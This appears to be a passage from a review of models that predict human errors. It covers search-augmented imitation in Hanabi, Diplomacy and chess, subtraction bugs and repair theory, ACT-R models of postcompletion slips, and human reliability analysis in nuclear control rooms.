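Jacob and colleagues found that the imitator made many errors by occasionally picking actions it gave low probability and by copying bad moves in its training data. In Hanabi, a few such errors can lose the whole game. If a network gives a serious error 2 percentage points too much probability on each turn, it has a 45 percent chance of making at least one extra error in 30 turns. Such a flaw would barely affect move-matching accuracy, which helps explain how an imitator can predict individual moves well and still be much weaker than the people it copies. Search corrected the problem because disastrous plays have much lower values than safe ones, and it left the human hinting conventions mostly intact.

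### Diplodocus and Cicero

With a single λ, every player in the model departs from the imitation policy to the same degree. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single λ with a range of values. In each simulated round, every player draws a λ from the range, so some act like the imitation policy and others play close to their best. The paper's agent, Diplodocus, uses this mixture to predict other players but chooses its own orders with a low λ.

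Diplodocus also trained against itself with the penalty applied and the human anchor fixed throughout, which affects how it evaluates positions. Some defensive lines in Diplomacy hold only if every defender plays accurately. An agent that modeled the other players as blundering as often as an imitation network does would undervalue those lines. Diplodocus models them as human-like players who make fewer gross errors than that network.

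Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one program and six humans in each game. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. A program trained to exploit the plain imitator came sixth, and one trained only by playing itself came 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than the sixth-place program. In a separate test, one version's network stayed good at predicting held-out human games throughout training, while agents trained without an anchor drifted away from human play.

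Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. Their agent, Cicero, predicts each player's likely orders from the conversation as well as the board, so a promise of support can change the forecast. A planning algorithm then adjusts these predictions to account for how good each action is. The resulting plan steers a language model that writes Cicero's messages. In 40 games in an online league in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. These results measure playing strength, to which the language model also contributed, so they are only indirect evidence of how well Cicero predicted people.

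Later work has mostly used anchored learning to build partners for humans or substitutes for them. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the penalty at three stages of building a Hanabi agent. In two large experiments with human players, this agent did better than one trained only to respond well to an imitator. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) created four artificial Hanabi players that stand in for humans when researchers test cooperative agents. These players began as imitators and then improved by reinforcement learning, with a similar penalty keeping them close to human play. In Go, KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers a 2024 network that predicts human moves at different ranks and in different periods. Users can combine it with KataGo to make the program's play more human-like.

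### Planning in strong and weak players

The chess results suggest that stronger players plan more. As players' ratings rose, search improved predictions more and the best value of c fell, so the most accurate predictions for strong players gave more weight to calculated values. Each Maia also gained more from search when predicting players rated above those it had learned from. Search therefore changed the model's moves in roughly the direction that human moves change as players improve.

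Another explanation is that search adds information about which moves are good, and strong players choose good moves more often, however they find them. Search would therefore make even a master who recognizes the right move at a glance easier to predict. Older psychological research supports this possibility. Carlson (2026) recounts in *Matilda* that Adriaan de Groot found chess masters calculate little more than weaker players do, and that William Chase and Herbert Simon traced expert skill mainly to perception.

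Time limits give a better test of the planning explanation because they vary among players with similar ratings. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved predictions for 1900-rated players by 0.8 points in three-minute games and 1.7 points in ten-minute games. For 1500-rated players, the gains were 0.2 and 0.7 points. Players with more time can calculate more, whereas instant recognition should depend less on time. The figures for individual time limits are noisy, but the overall trend fits the planning explanation.

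Carlson's system, Matilda, provides evidence from much stronger players. It scores Maia-3's 16 most probable moves with Stockfish and uses a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities based on those scores. The network can learn to give the scores more weight in some positions than in others, instead of using a fixed λ. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the engine's scores. The scores lowered log loss by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1 percent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6 percent for those above 3000. Scores from Leela gave similar results, though with a smaller gain in the highest rating group.

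Some of the accounts at this level may be computers. Carlson found that known bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up at least 76 percent of the unfiltered data above 3000, and removed them. Any players who secretly used an engine and escaped detection would still make search look more useful than it is. The results also don't show that planning starts to matter at 2800. Matilda's gains below that rating were tiny, but it received no engine scores for those players in the fast games that make up most of the data.

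Carlson's Go experiment avoids part of the cheating problem because it includes professional games from 2014 and 2015, before engines could beat top professionals. Search scores lowered log loss by 1.8 percent for those games and by 2.2 percent for games from 2025. The effect was about zero for strong amateurs on a Go server. Professionals usually have much more time per move than amateurs online, so the difference may reflect time as well as skill.

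On balance, the evidence suggests that calculation explains part of what strong players do, especially when they have time. We can infer much less from it about weak players. Tree search assumes that both sides will answer each move sensibly. A beginner might plan three moves ahead but forget that the opponent can interfere, and tree search would model that planning poorly. Maia 1100's estimates of who is winning also come from games in which players often lost their advantage, so those estimates may be a poor guide for any search. The small gain from search at 1100 is therefore weak evidence that beginners don't plan.

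A predictor can sometimes gain the benefits of planning without explicit search. Maia-3, which does no search, improved on the original Maias several times as much as Jacob and colleagues' search did. A larger network with more information about the game may learn to recognize some moves that a smaller one could find only by searching.

Search seems to improve predictions most when strong players avoid a tempting mistake. Carlson found the largest benefit, a 41 percent reduction in log loss, in positions where the move Maia-3 ranked as most likely failed tactically and the human did not play it. With accurate values, a model can predict that an expert will probably reject such a move. To predict that someone will play it, the search would have to make the same error, for example by stopping before the refutation. Jacob and colleagues' search could in principle do this, since it is shallow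 and uses networks trained on human games, but they did not report its accuracy on blunders separately.

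## Subtraction errors as faulty procedures

A child working out 52 − 17 on paper writes 45 instead of 35. The child presumably wanted the right answer, but that goal doesn't explain why the answer was 45 and not 33 or 48. The noisy-rational rule makes all wrong answers equally likely if they are equally bad, and makes 34 and 36 the most likely errors if near misses count as better.

Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, whichever is on top. For 52 − 17, the child calculates 7 − 2 = 5 in the units column and 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens column, and answers 45 instead of 35. The same procedure predicts answers of 57 to 81 − 38 and 67 to 80 − 27. If this very small process model is right, it predicts every digit the child writes.

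Teachers can easily miss such patterns. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his errors were random. When a column added up to more than nine, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the units digit. One word problem asked how far a family would travel in total if it had covered 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He set up the right sum but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

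### Diagnosing a bug

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed a program called BUGGY to model errors like these. It represents a skill as a network of smaller skills. To subtract, a child must be able to compare two digits, find their difference, decide when to borrow, borrow, and work through the columns from right to left. Borrowing requires adding ten to the top digit of the current column and taking one from the column to its left. A bug replaces one part of the network with a faulty version and leaves the rest alone. Running the altered network produces the answers that a child with that bug would give.

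Diagnosis means searching for a bug, or a set of bugs, that reproduces a child's answers. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists the subtraction bugs the group had found by then. One of them, Smaller-From-Larger, is the procedure described above. A child with Borrow-No-Decrement adds ten to the top digit but never takes one from the next column. A child with Smaller-From-Larger-With-Borrow takes one from the next column but then subtracts the smaller digit from the larger as if no borrowing had happened.

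| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller-From-Larger | Borrow-No-Decrement | Smaller-From-Larger-With-Borrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 62 − 44 | 18 | 22 | 28 | 12 |
| 306 − 148 | 158 | 242 | 268 | 152 |

An answer of 45 to the first problem rules out the third bug but fits the other two, which give the same result whenever the bottom digit is five more than the top one. The second problem distinguishes them because its units digits differ by two. If the child answers 22, only Smaller-From-Larger remains, and it predicts 242 for the third problem. All three digits of that answer are wrong, so if the child writes it, that is strong evidence for the diagnosis.

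A faulty procedure can also produce a right answer. A child with the third bug would get the first problem right, and would get full marks on a test in which every borrowing problem had the same five-digit gap.

Diagnosis is harder in practice because many children have more than one bug. Brown and VanLehn's list has 89 bugs, which makes 3,916 possible pairs, and one bug can hide the effects of another.

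### How much the bugs explain

Brown and Burton published their main study in 1978. As Schoenfeld (1982) recounts in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, they gave 15 subtraction problems to 1,325 pupils and compared the answers with a list of nine common bugs. The bugs could account for more than 40 percent of the errors. On more than 20 percent of the answer sheets, a single bug reproduced every answer, and about another 20 percent came close to matching a single bug.

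Among these pupils were 107 who did not know how to borrow from zero. They missed all six problems that required it, so an ordinary marking scheme would have given them 60 percent. Someone who knew only that mark might guess that each pupil had a 60 percent chance of solving any problem, but knowing the bug would let them predict which six the pupil would miss.

A bug that reproduces a whole sheet of answers is unlikely to match them by luck. But more than half of the errors fit none of the nine bugs. Some of these were probably slips of attention, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5, which even experts make. Others came from bugs not yet on the list. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that Debuggy, an automated successor to BUGGY, helped researchers identify 76 subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils, fewer than the 89 on the earlier list. Even so,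 Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that subtraction programs had failed to diagnose about half of the children.

Adding bugs to the list is also a weak explanation. Brown and VanLehn called their own catalogue an intentionally "ad hoc theory of bugs" because they had written it in the most flexible language they could find. Such a catalogue can describe almost any consistent error after someone has seen it, but it cannot predict which bugs children will have in a skill that nobody has studied, or explain why they have these bugs and not others.

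### Repair theory

Brown and Kurt VanLehn tried to answer those questions with repair theory. They proposed that many bugs begin when a child follows an incomplete procedure and reaches an impasse, a step the child believes is impossible. A computer program would stop there, but a child taking a test usually improvises a way past the impasse. They called this improvisation a repair.

Brown and VanLehn's model starts with a set of rules for correct subtraction and deletes one. Deletion was a convenient way to generate the incomplete procedures that a child might have halfway through the lessons, not a claim that children learn the whole procedure and then forget part of it. The program then works through problems until it gets stuck, and tries a small set of general repairs.

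Suppose a subtraction procedure is missing the rule for when to borrow. On 52 − 17, it gets stuck trying to take 7 from 2. One repair is to give up on the problem. Another is to swap the digits and take 2 from 7, which leads to the answer 45. A third is to use counting instead. A child with two apples who has to give away seven ends up with none, so the units digit is 0 and the answer is 40. Researchers had seen children do all of these. Two other repairs, adding the digits to get 49 and copying the top digit to get 42, led to bugs that nobody had observed by the end of 1979.

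Skipping the column would leave a gap in the answer. The model includes "critics", which reject repairs whose results look wrong to a child, and one of them forbids gaps. Some children do leave gaps, so the theory fails to predict this real bug. Brown and VanLehn accepted this because, without the critic, the model would also have predicted that some children borrow correctly and then leave the column blank, a prediction the researchers considered absurd.

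Some bugs arise without an impasse. If the model loses the rule for taking one from the next column, it never gets stuck, and it produces the Borrow-No-Decrement bug. So the two explanations for the answer 45 have different origins.

The model generated 33 procedures. By December 1979, researchers had observed 21 of them as bugs, up from 16 when they first tested the theory that September. The newly found bugs are some of the best evidence for the theory, since it predicted them before they were observed. Of the remaining procedures, ten had not been observed, one was a correct way to subtract, and one was a clear mistake, describing a child who can borrow perfectly, even from zero, but only ever answers the units column.

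The larger problem was that the theory covered only 21 of the 89 known bugs. Brown and VanLehn could raise this to 43 by allowing impasses under nine extra conditions, such as a zero on top. But they left this version out of the theory because they had chosen the conditions to fit the data, and it generated about 180 procedures, most of which were neither known bugs nor correct.

VanLehn later explained some of the missing bugs by looking at how children learn, work he developed in *Mind Bugs* (1990). Children with a bug called Always-Borrow-Left always borrow from the leftmost column, so they answer 365 − 109 with 166 instead of 256. The textbooks in VanLehn's sample introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, where the next column to the left is also the leftmost, so a child cannot tell from the examples whether to borrow from the next column or the leftmost one. Six of 375 pupils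 with bugs had this one. Predicting it requires knowing what examples the child has seen as well as how the child reasons.

### Children whose bugs change

Brown and VanLehn were shocked to find that a child could have one bug on a test and a different one a few days later. They had assumed that children's bugs were as stable as bugs in a computer program, which stay until someone fixes them. According to repair theory, the gap in the child's knowledge stays the same, but the child may forget the earlier repair and invent another.

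The theory predicts which bugs can replace each other. Suppose a child who doesn't know how to borrow from zero has to solve 404 − 187, which is 217. If the child skips the step of taking one from the next column, the answer is 227. If the child passes over the zero and takes one from the 4 instead, the answer is 127. Both are repairs to the same impasse, so a child might give one answer one day and the other a few days later. A third bug, in which the child changes the zero to 9 and stops there, gives 317. It comes from a different gap in the child's knowledge, so a child should not switch to it from the other two. Brown and VanLehn had only anecdotal evidence for such patterns in 1980, but VanLehn reports that he later found the predicted kinds of instability.

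Children can also change repairs during a test. VanLehn reproduces the work of one pupil who had apparently learned borrowing from two-column problems. The pupil skipped the step of taking one from another column on three problems, took it from the correct column on two, and took it from the leftmost column on seven. All three are repairs to the same impasse. But an explanation that allows three repairs and slips can fit one pupil's answers much more easily than a single bug can, so the theory's prediction that certain changes will not happen is a better test of it.

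Instability also limits prediction. Someone who knows which rule a child lacks can narrow the next answer to a few possibilities, but may not know which repair the child will choose. Repair theory does not give the probability of each repair, so it does not give a distribution over errors, and nobody can calculate its log loss. Brown and VanLehn suggested multiplying the probability of an impasse by the probability of a repair. They noticed that skipping a step and swapping digits were common repairs across many impasses, but only about a dozen bugs occurred often enough to compare reliably.

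### Other classrooms and other subjects

If bugs depend on lessons, a catalogue of bugs from one school may not fit another. Many of the bugs on Brown and VanLehn's list involve borrowing from zero. Older British lessons taught children to add ten to the top digit and then add one to the bottom digit of the next column. Children who use this method never borrow from a zero, so they cannot have those bugs. Bugs also vary with the medium. Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, found that the most common subtraction bug among children using a computer program seemed not to occur on paper. Partway through borrowing, children with this bug subtracted the tens digits instead of taking one from the top tens digit.

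Repair theory partly answers this objection, because it lets the procedure change while the general repairs stay the same. But Brown and VanLehn had not tested it outside subtraction when they published it. Researchers in other areas compiled new lists of bugs. VanLehn reports 68 for adding fractions, 57 for signed numbers and several dozen for simple equations.

Some algebra errors look like a reversed relationship rather than a missing step. Schoenfeld describes research by John Clement, Jack Lochhead and Elliot Soloway, who asked college students to write an equation for "there are six times as many students as professors". The answer is S = 6P, and 63 percent got it right. On three similar problems, only about 30 percent did. More than four-fifths of the wrong answers reversed the relationship, as in 6S = P. Yet the students solved over 95 percent of the ordinary equations and ratio problems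 they were given.

Students may have translated the sentence word by word, but that can't fully explain the error, because they made the same reversal when the information came from a picture of red and blue airplanes. Many seem to have read the equation as a description of six students beside one professor, rather than as a way to calculate one number from the other. In a related experiment, only 9 of 17 engineers wrote a correct equation for this kind of problem. The next day, all 17 wrote a correct computer program for a similar one. Predicting this systematic error would require knowing how people interpret an equation as well as what steps they can perform.

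### Whether diagnosis helps teaching

Brown and Burton hoped that teachers could correct a bug more easily once they knew what it was. Studies by Derek Sleeman and colleagues in 1989 cast doubt on this. As Nicolson recounts, human tutors taught some algebra students by identifying each error and explaining why it was wrong, and taught others by only showing the correct method again. Both groups did better than students who got no extra help, but neither did better than the other.

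Nicolson tested whether diagnosing children's errors helps to correct them, using SUMIT, an arithmetic program that could recognize up to 20 bugs in each operation. Nicolson split a class of nine-year-olds into two matched groups, and each child used the program for two half-hour sessions. One version responded to errors with a message about the likely cause. The other told children to try again and explained the correct method after three errors. Children who used the first version eliminated significantly more bugs. Their test scores also rose more, by 0.75 standard deviations compared with 0.30, but this difference was not statistically significant.

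The trial was small, and a few children who started with low scores produced most of the gains. The diagnostic version may also have helped because it gave useful advice sooner, not because it identified the bug. In any case, Sleeman's result casts doubt on whether diagnosing bugs helps teachers, not on whether bugs predict children's answers. If teaching the correct method works well for every bug, a teacher has little need to know which one a child has, even when the diagnosis predicts the child's answers perfectly.

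According to Nicolson, most later tutoring programs kept some kind of bug catalogue. Model-tracing tutors apply the idea to individual steps. They contain rules for correct steps and often for common mistakes, and they search for a rule that would produce the student's latest step. The best known are the Cognitive Tutors, which, as LearnLab notes, give feedback after each step. Checking one step at a time makes diagnosis easier, since the program doesn't have to infer a whole procedure from a page of finished answers.

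Other designers left out the bugs and built tutors that contain only constraints on correct work (Ohlsson, 2015). One constraint might be that a child who adds ten to a column must take one from the next. Such a tutor can recognize a mistake and identify the principle it violates, but it can't predict what the child will write next. Researchers have also tried to find bugs without compiling a list by hand. The program in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* infers faulty procedures directly from answers, and its developers tested it on the work of about 300 students. It still needs problems on which rival procedures give different answers, since no program could tell from 52 − 17 = 45 alone which bug a child has.

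## Slips in routine tasks and control rooms

A traveler copies a passport on a library photocopier, picks up the copy and walks off, leaving the passport under the lid. Unlike children with subtraction bugs, who follow a faulty procedure, this traveler knows the right one and has probably used it many times. The traveler's goal is again a poor guide to the error. Losing a passport is much worse than making one copy too many, so the noisy-rational rule, which treats worse errors as less likely, would rank this among the least likely errors at a photocopier.

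In 1981 the psychologist Donald Norman separated slips, in which a person intends the right thing but does something else, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* narrowed "slip" to failures of attention, such as pressing the wrong button, and used "lapse" for failures of memory, such as leaving a passport behind. Many researchers still call both slips.

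Reason also adapted three levels of performance from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level, where slips and lapses occur, people carry out practiced actions with little conscious control. At the rule-based level, they recognize a situation and apply a stored rule. They go wrong if the rule doesn't fit the situation or is itself faulty, as subtraction bugs are. At the knowledge-based level, they have no rule and must reason from what they know, so a false belief can mislead them.

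To predict a lapse, we need to know what is likely to be in the person's memory when each step is due.

### The forgotten last step

A postcompletion error is forgetting a step that comes after the main goal has been met. *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (Byrne and Bovair, 1997) gives the example of leaving a bank card in the machine after taking the cash. Byrne and Bovair studied the error with a computer game in which players had to switch on a tracker before firing at an enemy ship and switch it off once the ship was destroyed. Some players also had to remember a series of letters as they played.

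*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) summarizes the results. Players with a high memory capacity and no letters to remember left the tracker on about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for players with a low capacity who also had to remember letters.

*Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection* (Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann, 2015) describes Byrne and Bovair's process model of the error. Each item in the model's memory has an activation, a number that represents how available it is. The main goal of destroying the ship passes activation to subgoals, which pass it on to individual steps. A subgoal remains accessible only while its activation is above a threshold. Destroying the ship satisfies the main goal before the player has switched off the tracker, so the last subgoal loses its main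 source of activation. The total supply of activation is limited, and remembering letters uses up some of it. If there are enough letters to remember, the last subgoal's activation drops below the threshold and the model skips the step.

Later experiments with the same game tested ways to prevent the error. Li and colleagues report that praising good performance and pointing out poor performance helped no more than practice alone. A visual cue that appeared just before the last step eliminated the error, while a fixed cue that appeared earlier had no reliable effect. Redesigning the task so that players had to switch off the tracker before finishing also eliminated it. Praise is a weak incentive, so higher stakes might still help, but these results fit a failure of memory much better than a lack of motivation.

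### How memories fade and return

Most later models of these errors use ACT-R, a computer framework for simulating human thought. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, sets out its equation for the activation of a memory, to which simulations add random noise:

A = B + Σ Wⱼ · Sⱼ + noise

B = ln(Σ tₖ^(−0.5))

The base level B rises with frequent and recent use of the memory, and each tₖ is the time since one past use. The second term is the contribution from cues, where Wⱼ is how much attention cue j receives and Sⱼ is how strongly that cue is associated with the memory.

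A person can recall a memory only if its activation is above a threshold τ. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with spread s, as ACT-R assumes, and A now stands for activation before noise, the chance of this is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − τ)/s))

This is the noisy-rational rule for a choice between two options, with activation in place of value. The model still treats errors as partly random, but a faded memory or a missing cue makes them likely, rather than a small difference in value between the options.

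Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, applied these equations to intentions. They argued that goals fade like any other memory, whereas many earlier theories had assumed that people keep their goals in a special store, where each one stays intact until needed. They simplified the base level to ln(n/√T), where n is how often the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the goal's age in seconds.

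Suppose someone spends one second fixing a goal in mind, bringing it up once every tenth of a second. The goal's activation is then ln(10), or 2.30. If the person thinks about something else for the next 75 seconds, it falls to ln(10/√76), or 0.14. Altmann and Trafton set the threshold at 0 and the noise at 0.3, which gives these chances of recall:

| Situation | Activation | Chance of recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
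| Just after setting the goal | 2.30 | Over 99.9% |
| 75 seconds later, no cue | 0.14 | 61% |
| 75 seconds later, with a cue that adds 1 | 1.14 | 98% |

These figures leave out competition from other goals. In the full model, people retrieve whichever goal is most active, so they may retrieve a newer goal instead of an older one that is still above the threshold. Altmann and Trafton concluded that for postcompletion steps "the default tendency is to make such errors, not avoid them". People usually remember the last step because they have learned to associate it with the step before it, which then acts as a cue.

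Altmann and Trafton also criticized how forgetting works in Byrne and Bovair's model, where a finished goal loses activation only when something else in memory takes it. When there is little else to remember, finished goals would stay active and interfere, so a lighter memory load should cause more errors. Letting memories decay with time avoids this awkward prediction.

### Interruptions at different steps

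If each step is the cue for the next, an interruption should cause the most errors on the step right after it. Li and colleagues tested this with a simulated doughnut machine. Participants filled in settings for five compartments in a fixed order and had to select each compartment before using it. They then started the machine, dismissed a report on the finished doughnuts and cleaned the machine, which was the postcompletion step. On some trials, a 75-second arithmetic task interrupted them either just before cleaning or earlier in the procedure. The table gives average error rates for the 31 participants whose data Li and colleagues analyzed.

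| Error | Immediately after an interruption | Later after an interruption | No interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting to clean the machine | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Going to the wrong compartment | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Not selecting a compartment before using it | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

The first two rows confirm the prediction. An interruption just before the cleaning step more than tripled the rate of forgetting to clean, while an earlier interruption made almost no difference. In a second experiment, when participants needed to clean the machine on only a third of trials, they forgot 27 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent in the first. This also fits the theory, since less practice should weaken the association between the last two steps.

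The third row is a problem for the theory because the memory model correctly predicted when two kinds of error would become more common but did not explain the most common kind. That error, failing to select a compartment, accounted for 172 of the 330 errors in the first experiment, three times as many as forgetting to clean. Li and colleagues had expected interruptions not to affect it, because the machine adds this step and it is not a natural part of making doughnuts. But they acknowledged that the memory model does not distinguish between steps in this way.

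Even very short interruptions can make people lose their place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven simple decisions whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. For U they judged whether a character was underlined or italic, for N whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet, and so on. Occasionally they were interrupted and had to type a few characters before continuing. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of errors in the order of steps, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The interruptions did not affect how often students gave a wrong answer at the right step, so they did not simply make people more careless.

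Because each step has its own pair of response keys, a wrong key shows which step the student had in mind. This gives researchers an error distribution to predict. Altmann and colleagues found that when students went to the wrong step, it was usually close to the correct one.

Tamborello and colleagues built an ACT-R model that explains skipped and repeated steps differently. Each step is a strong cue for the next one and a weaker cue for the few after that. Noise occasionally makes one of those later steps more active than the correct one, and the model skips ahead. After an interruption, the model has to recall the last step it completed. It may instead recall an earlier step whose memory is still active, and then it repeats work it has already done. If it recalls the wrong step at the start of the interruption, it rehearses that step until the interruption ends, which makes the error harder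 to undo.

The study compared 1,000 simulated participants with 300 people who had done the task with interruptions of about 13, 22 or 32 seconds. The model accounted for 87 percent of the variation in average error rates across conditions and types of error. That is a good fit to the averages, but it doesn't measure how well the model would predict an individual's next error.

The model carries over to other tasks, which is a better reason to take it seriously. According to *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, one model reproduced the effects of interruptions in UNRAVEL and in a simulated stock-trading task, as well as the combined effect of memory capacity and memory load in Byrne and Bovair's game. But researchers already knew about all these effects when they built the model, so reproducing them is a weaker test than Li and colleagues' prediction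 about the timing of interruptions.

### Putting a probability on an operator's error

Engineers estimate how likely an accident is at a nuclear power plant by combining the probabilities of the failures that could lead to it. Some of these failures are operators' errors, including failures to act. Human reliability analysis is the practice of estimating how likely these errors are. They are so rare that engineers can seldom count them.

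SPAR-H, a method used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts with a base error rate and multiplies it by eight factors for working conditions. According to the reference page *SPAR-H*, the base rate is 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out a known procedure. The factors are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and how well the work is organized.

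Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault. In the published tables, high stress doubles the error rate and little training multiplies it by 10:

0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2

If the crew also has barely enough time, the rate goes up by another factor of 10 and reaches 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavorable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. With p as the base rate and M as the product of the multipliers, which is 200 here, the error probability is

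p · M / (p · (M − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 = 0.67

This amounts to multiplying the odds of an error by 200. Under NRC guidance, analysts then adjust the result if the error depends on an earlier one, and apply a minimum value.

SPAR-H's arithmetic is easy to check, but its multipliers are harder to justify. Boring and Blackman traced most of them to THERP, an older method whose figures come partly from expert judgment. SPAR-H also models little of a crew's thinking beyond choosing between two base error rates. It can estimate how likely a crew is to fail at a diagnosis, but it can't predict what the crew will believe or do instead.

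Other methods start with the ways thinking can fail. Erik Hollnagel's CREAM, published in 1998, divides a task into observation, interpretation, planning and execution, and lists typical failures of each, such as observing the wrong object or making a faulty diagnosis. Each failure has a base probability, which the analyst adjusts for working conditions.

IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC, breaks a task into five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out actions, and coordination between teams. The analyst identifies how each function could fail and which conditions would make failure more likely. The method generally adds the effects of these conditions, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Two conditions with weights of 10 and 2 would raise a base rate 11 times if their effects add (1 + 9 + 1), and 20 times if they multiply. The NRC hired the Pacific Northwest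 National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA combines these effects. Analysts who break a task into mental functions still have to choose the numbers and decide how to combine them.

A third approach is to simulate the operators. IDAC, developed at the University of Maryland, models a crew that gathers information, makes decisions and acts while a simulated plant responds. In principle this could predict a sequence of errors in which each error changes what the crew sees next.

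### Fourteen crews in a simulator

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) compared predictions like these with the performance of 14 licensed crews, who worked through simulated accidents in a full-scale control room in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible failures, using methods that included SPAR-H and CREAM. The analysts did not know how the crews had done, and the staff who evaluated the crews did not know the predictions.

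One of the accidents was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, the part of the plant where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. Each crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in time in the standard version, but 7 did not in a harder version, where the radiation indicators that would normally reveal the leak had failed.

The analysts' probabilities for the same failure varied widely, even though they had detailed descriptions of each scenario and strict definitions of failure. A later review, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, describes the spread between predictions and results as "close to three digits", which probably means a factor of nearly 1,000. Some analysts gave low probabilities to the failures that turned out to be most common, and many ranked the failures in the wrong order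 of difficulty. No method was consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so users could not correct for a known bias.

Such differences can easily arise in SPAR-H. If an analyst rates the failed radiation indicators as "missing or misleading", the multiplier is 50 and the probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.5, the same as the share of crews that failed. If the analyst rates the displays only as "poor", the multiplier is 10 and the probability is 0.1. An analyst who doesn't realize how much the crews rely on those indicators might leave the probability at 0.01.

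Methods that describe how a crew could go wrong did better at explaining the errors. Two of them, ATHEANA and MERMOS, have analysts write accounts of how an accident might unfold and what could mislead the crew. The NRC found that these accounts often predicted what crews did. In one scenario, the plant lost its normal water supply to the steam generators, and two of the three water-level gauges gave false readings. Crews were supposed to start an emergency form of cooling before the generators boiled dry. Some were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not question the gauges, even though a display of recent trends could have alerted them. They would have had enough time to respond if they had noticed, so an analyst who concentrated on time pressure would have missed the main cause.

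But better accounts did not reliably lead to better probabilities. The NRC attributes this partly to the lack of a dependable way to turn an account into a number. Analysts using ATHEANA or MERMOS must rely on expert judgment for that step, and two analysts who agree on the account may still choose different probabilities. Some analysts using simpler methods correctly identified what would make a task hard but did not raise the probability of error to match. The simpler methods tended to be better for analyzing how operators carry out actions, and the narrative methods for analyzing how they judge the situation and decide what to do.

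Every crew that started emergency cooling too late to save the steam generators still met the next deadline, when the reactor core itself was in danger. Most analysts had also wrongly assumed that missing the first deadline would make a crew more likely to miss the second. The NRC suggests that analysts should have considered the new information a crew receives as conditions in the plant change, not just the crew's earlier failure.

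Three teams, including the IDAC team, used the study's scenarios or data in their simulations of operators, but the NRC did not compare the simulated results with the crews' performance. These simulations, the most detailed process models in the study, therefore provided no evidence about whether more detail improves prediction.

The study also could not fully separate a method's faults from those of the people using it, because it was not designed to have several teams apply each method. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) and *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) report on a follow-up at an American plant's simulator in which several teams did apply each method. Teams using the same method still analyzed the same scenario differently, which led to different predictions. Part of the disagreement in the international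 study therefore probably came from the analysts.

### What process detail adds when failures are rare

Fourteen crews are enough to show that a failure rate near 50 percent is not 1 percent, so the study is good evidence that some predictions were much too optimistic. It provides little evidence about whether the very low probabilities were right, because the sample is too small to distinguish between low rates. If the true rate were 10 percent, all 14 crews would still succeed about 23 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

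Memory researchers have an easier task because they can make errors common. In their first experiment, Li and colleagues controlled the conditions and recorded 341 opportunities for an error at each step. They could count the errors and check whether they increased when predicted. A control-room analyst may have an equally plausible explanation of an error but no comparable count to calibrate it with.

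With so little data, an account of how people think is most useful for finding and preventing likely errors. A bank can have its machines hold the cash until customers take their cards, even if it doesn't know whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 would otherwise forget them. A plant can likewise train crews to compare the water-level gauges with the trend display. To decide whether such a change is worth its cost, an analyst still has to estimate how often the error happens, using either observed failures or a model that has accurately predicted error rates in similar situations.

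## Anchoring and planning errors as the best use of limited thinking

Resource-rational analysis assumes that people pursue their goals as well as they can, given that thinking takes time and effort. Some errors are therefore sensible, because avoiding them would take more thought than it is worth. For example, a control-room crew that checked every gauge against every other would have little time left to deal with the accident, so skipping a check can be sensible even if that check would have revealed the problem.

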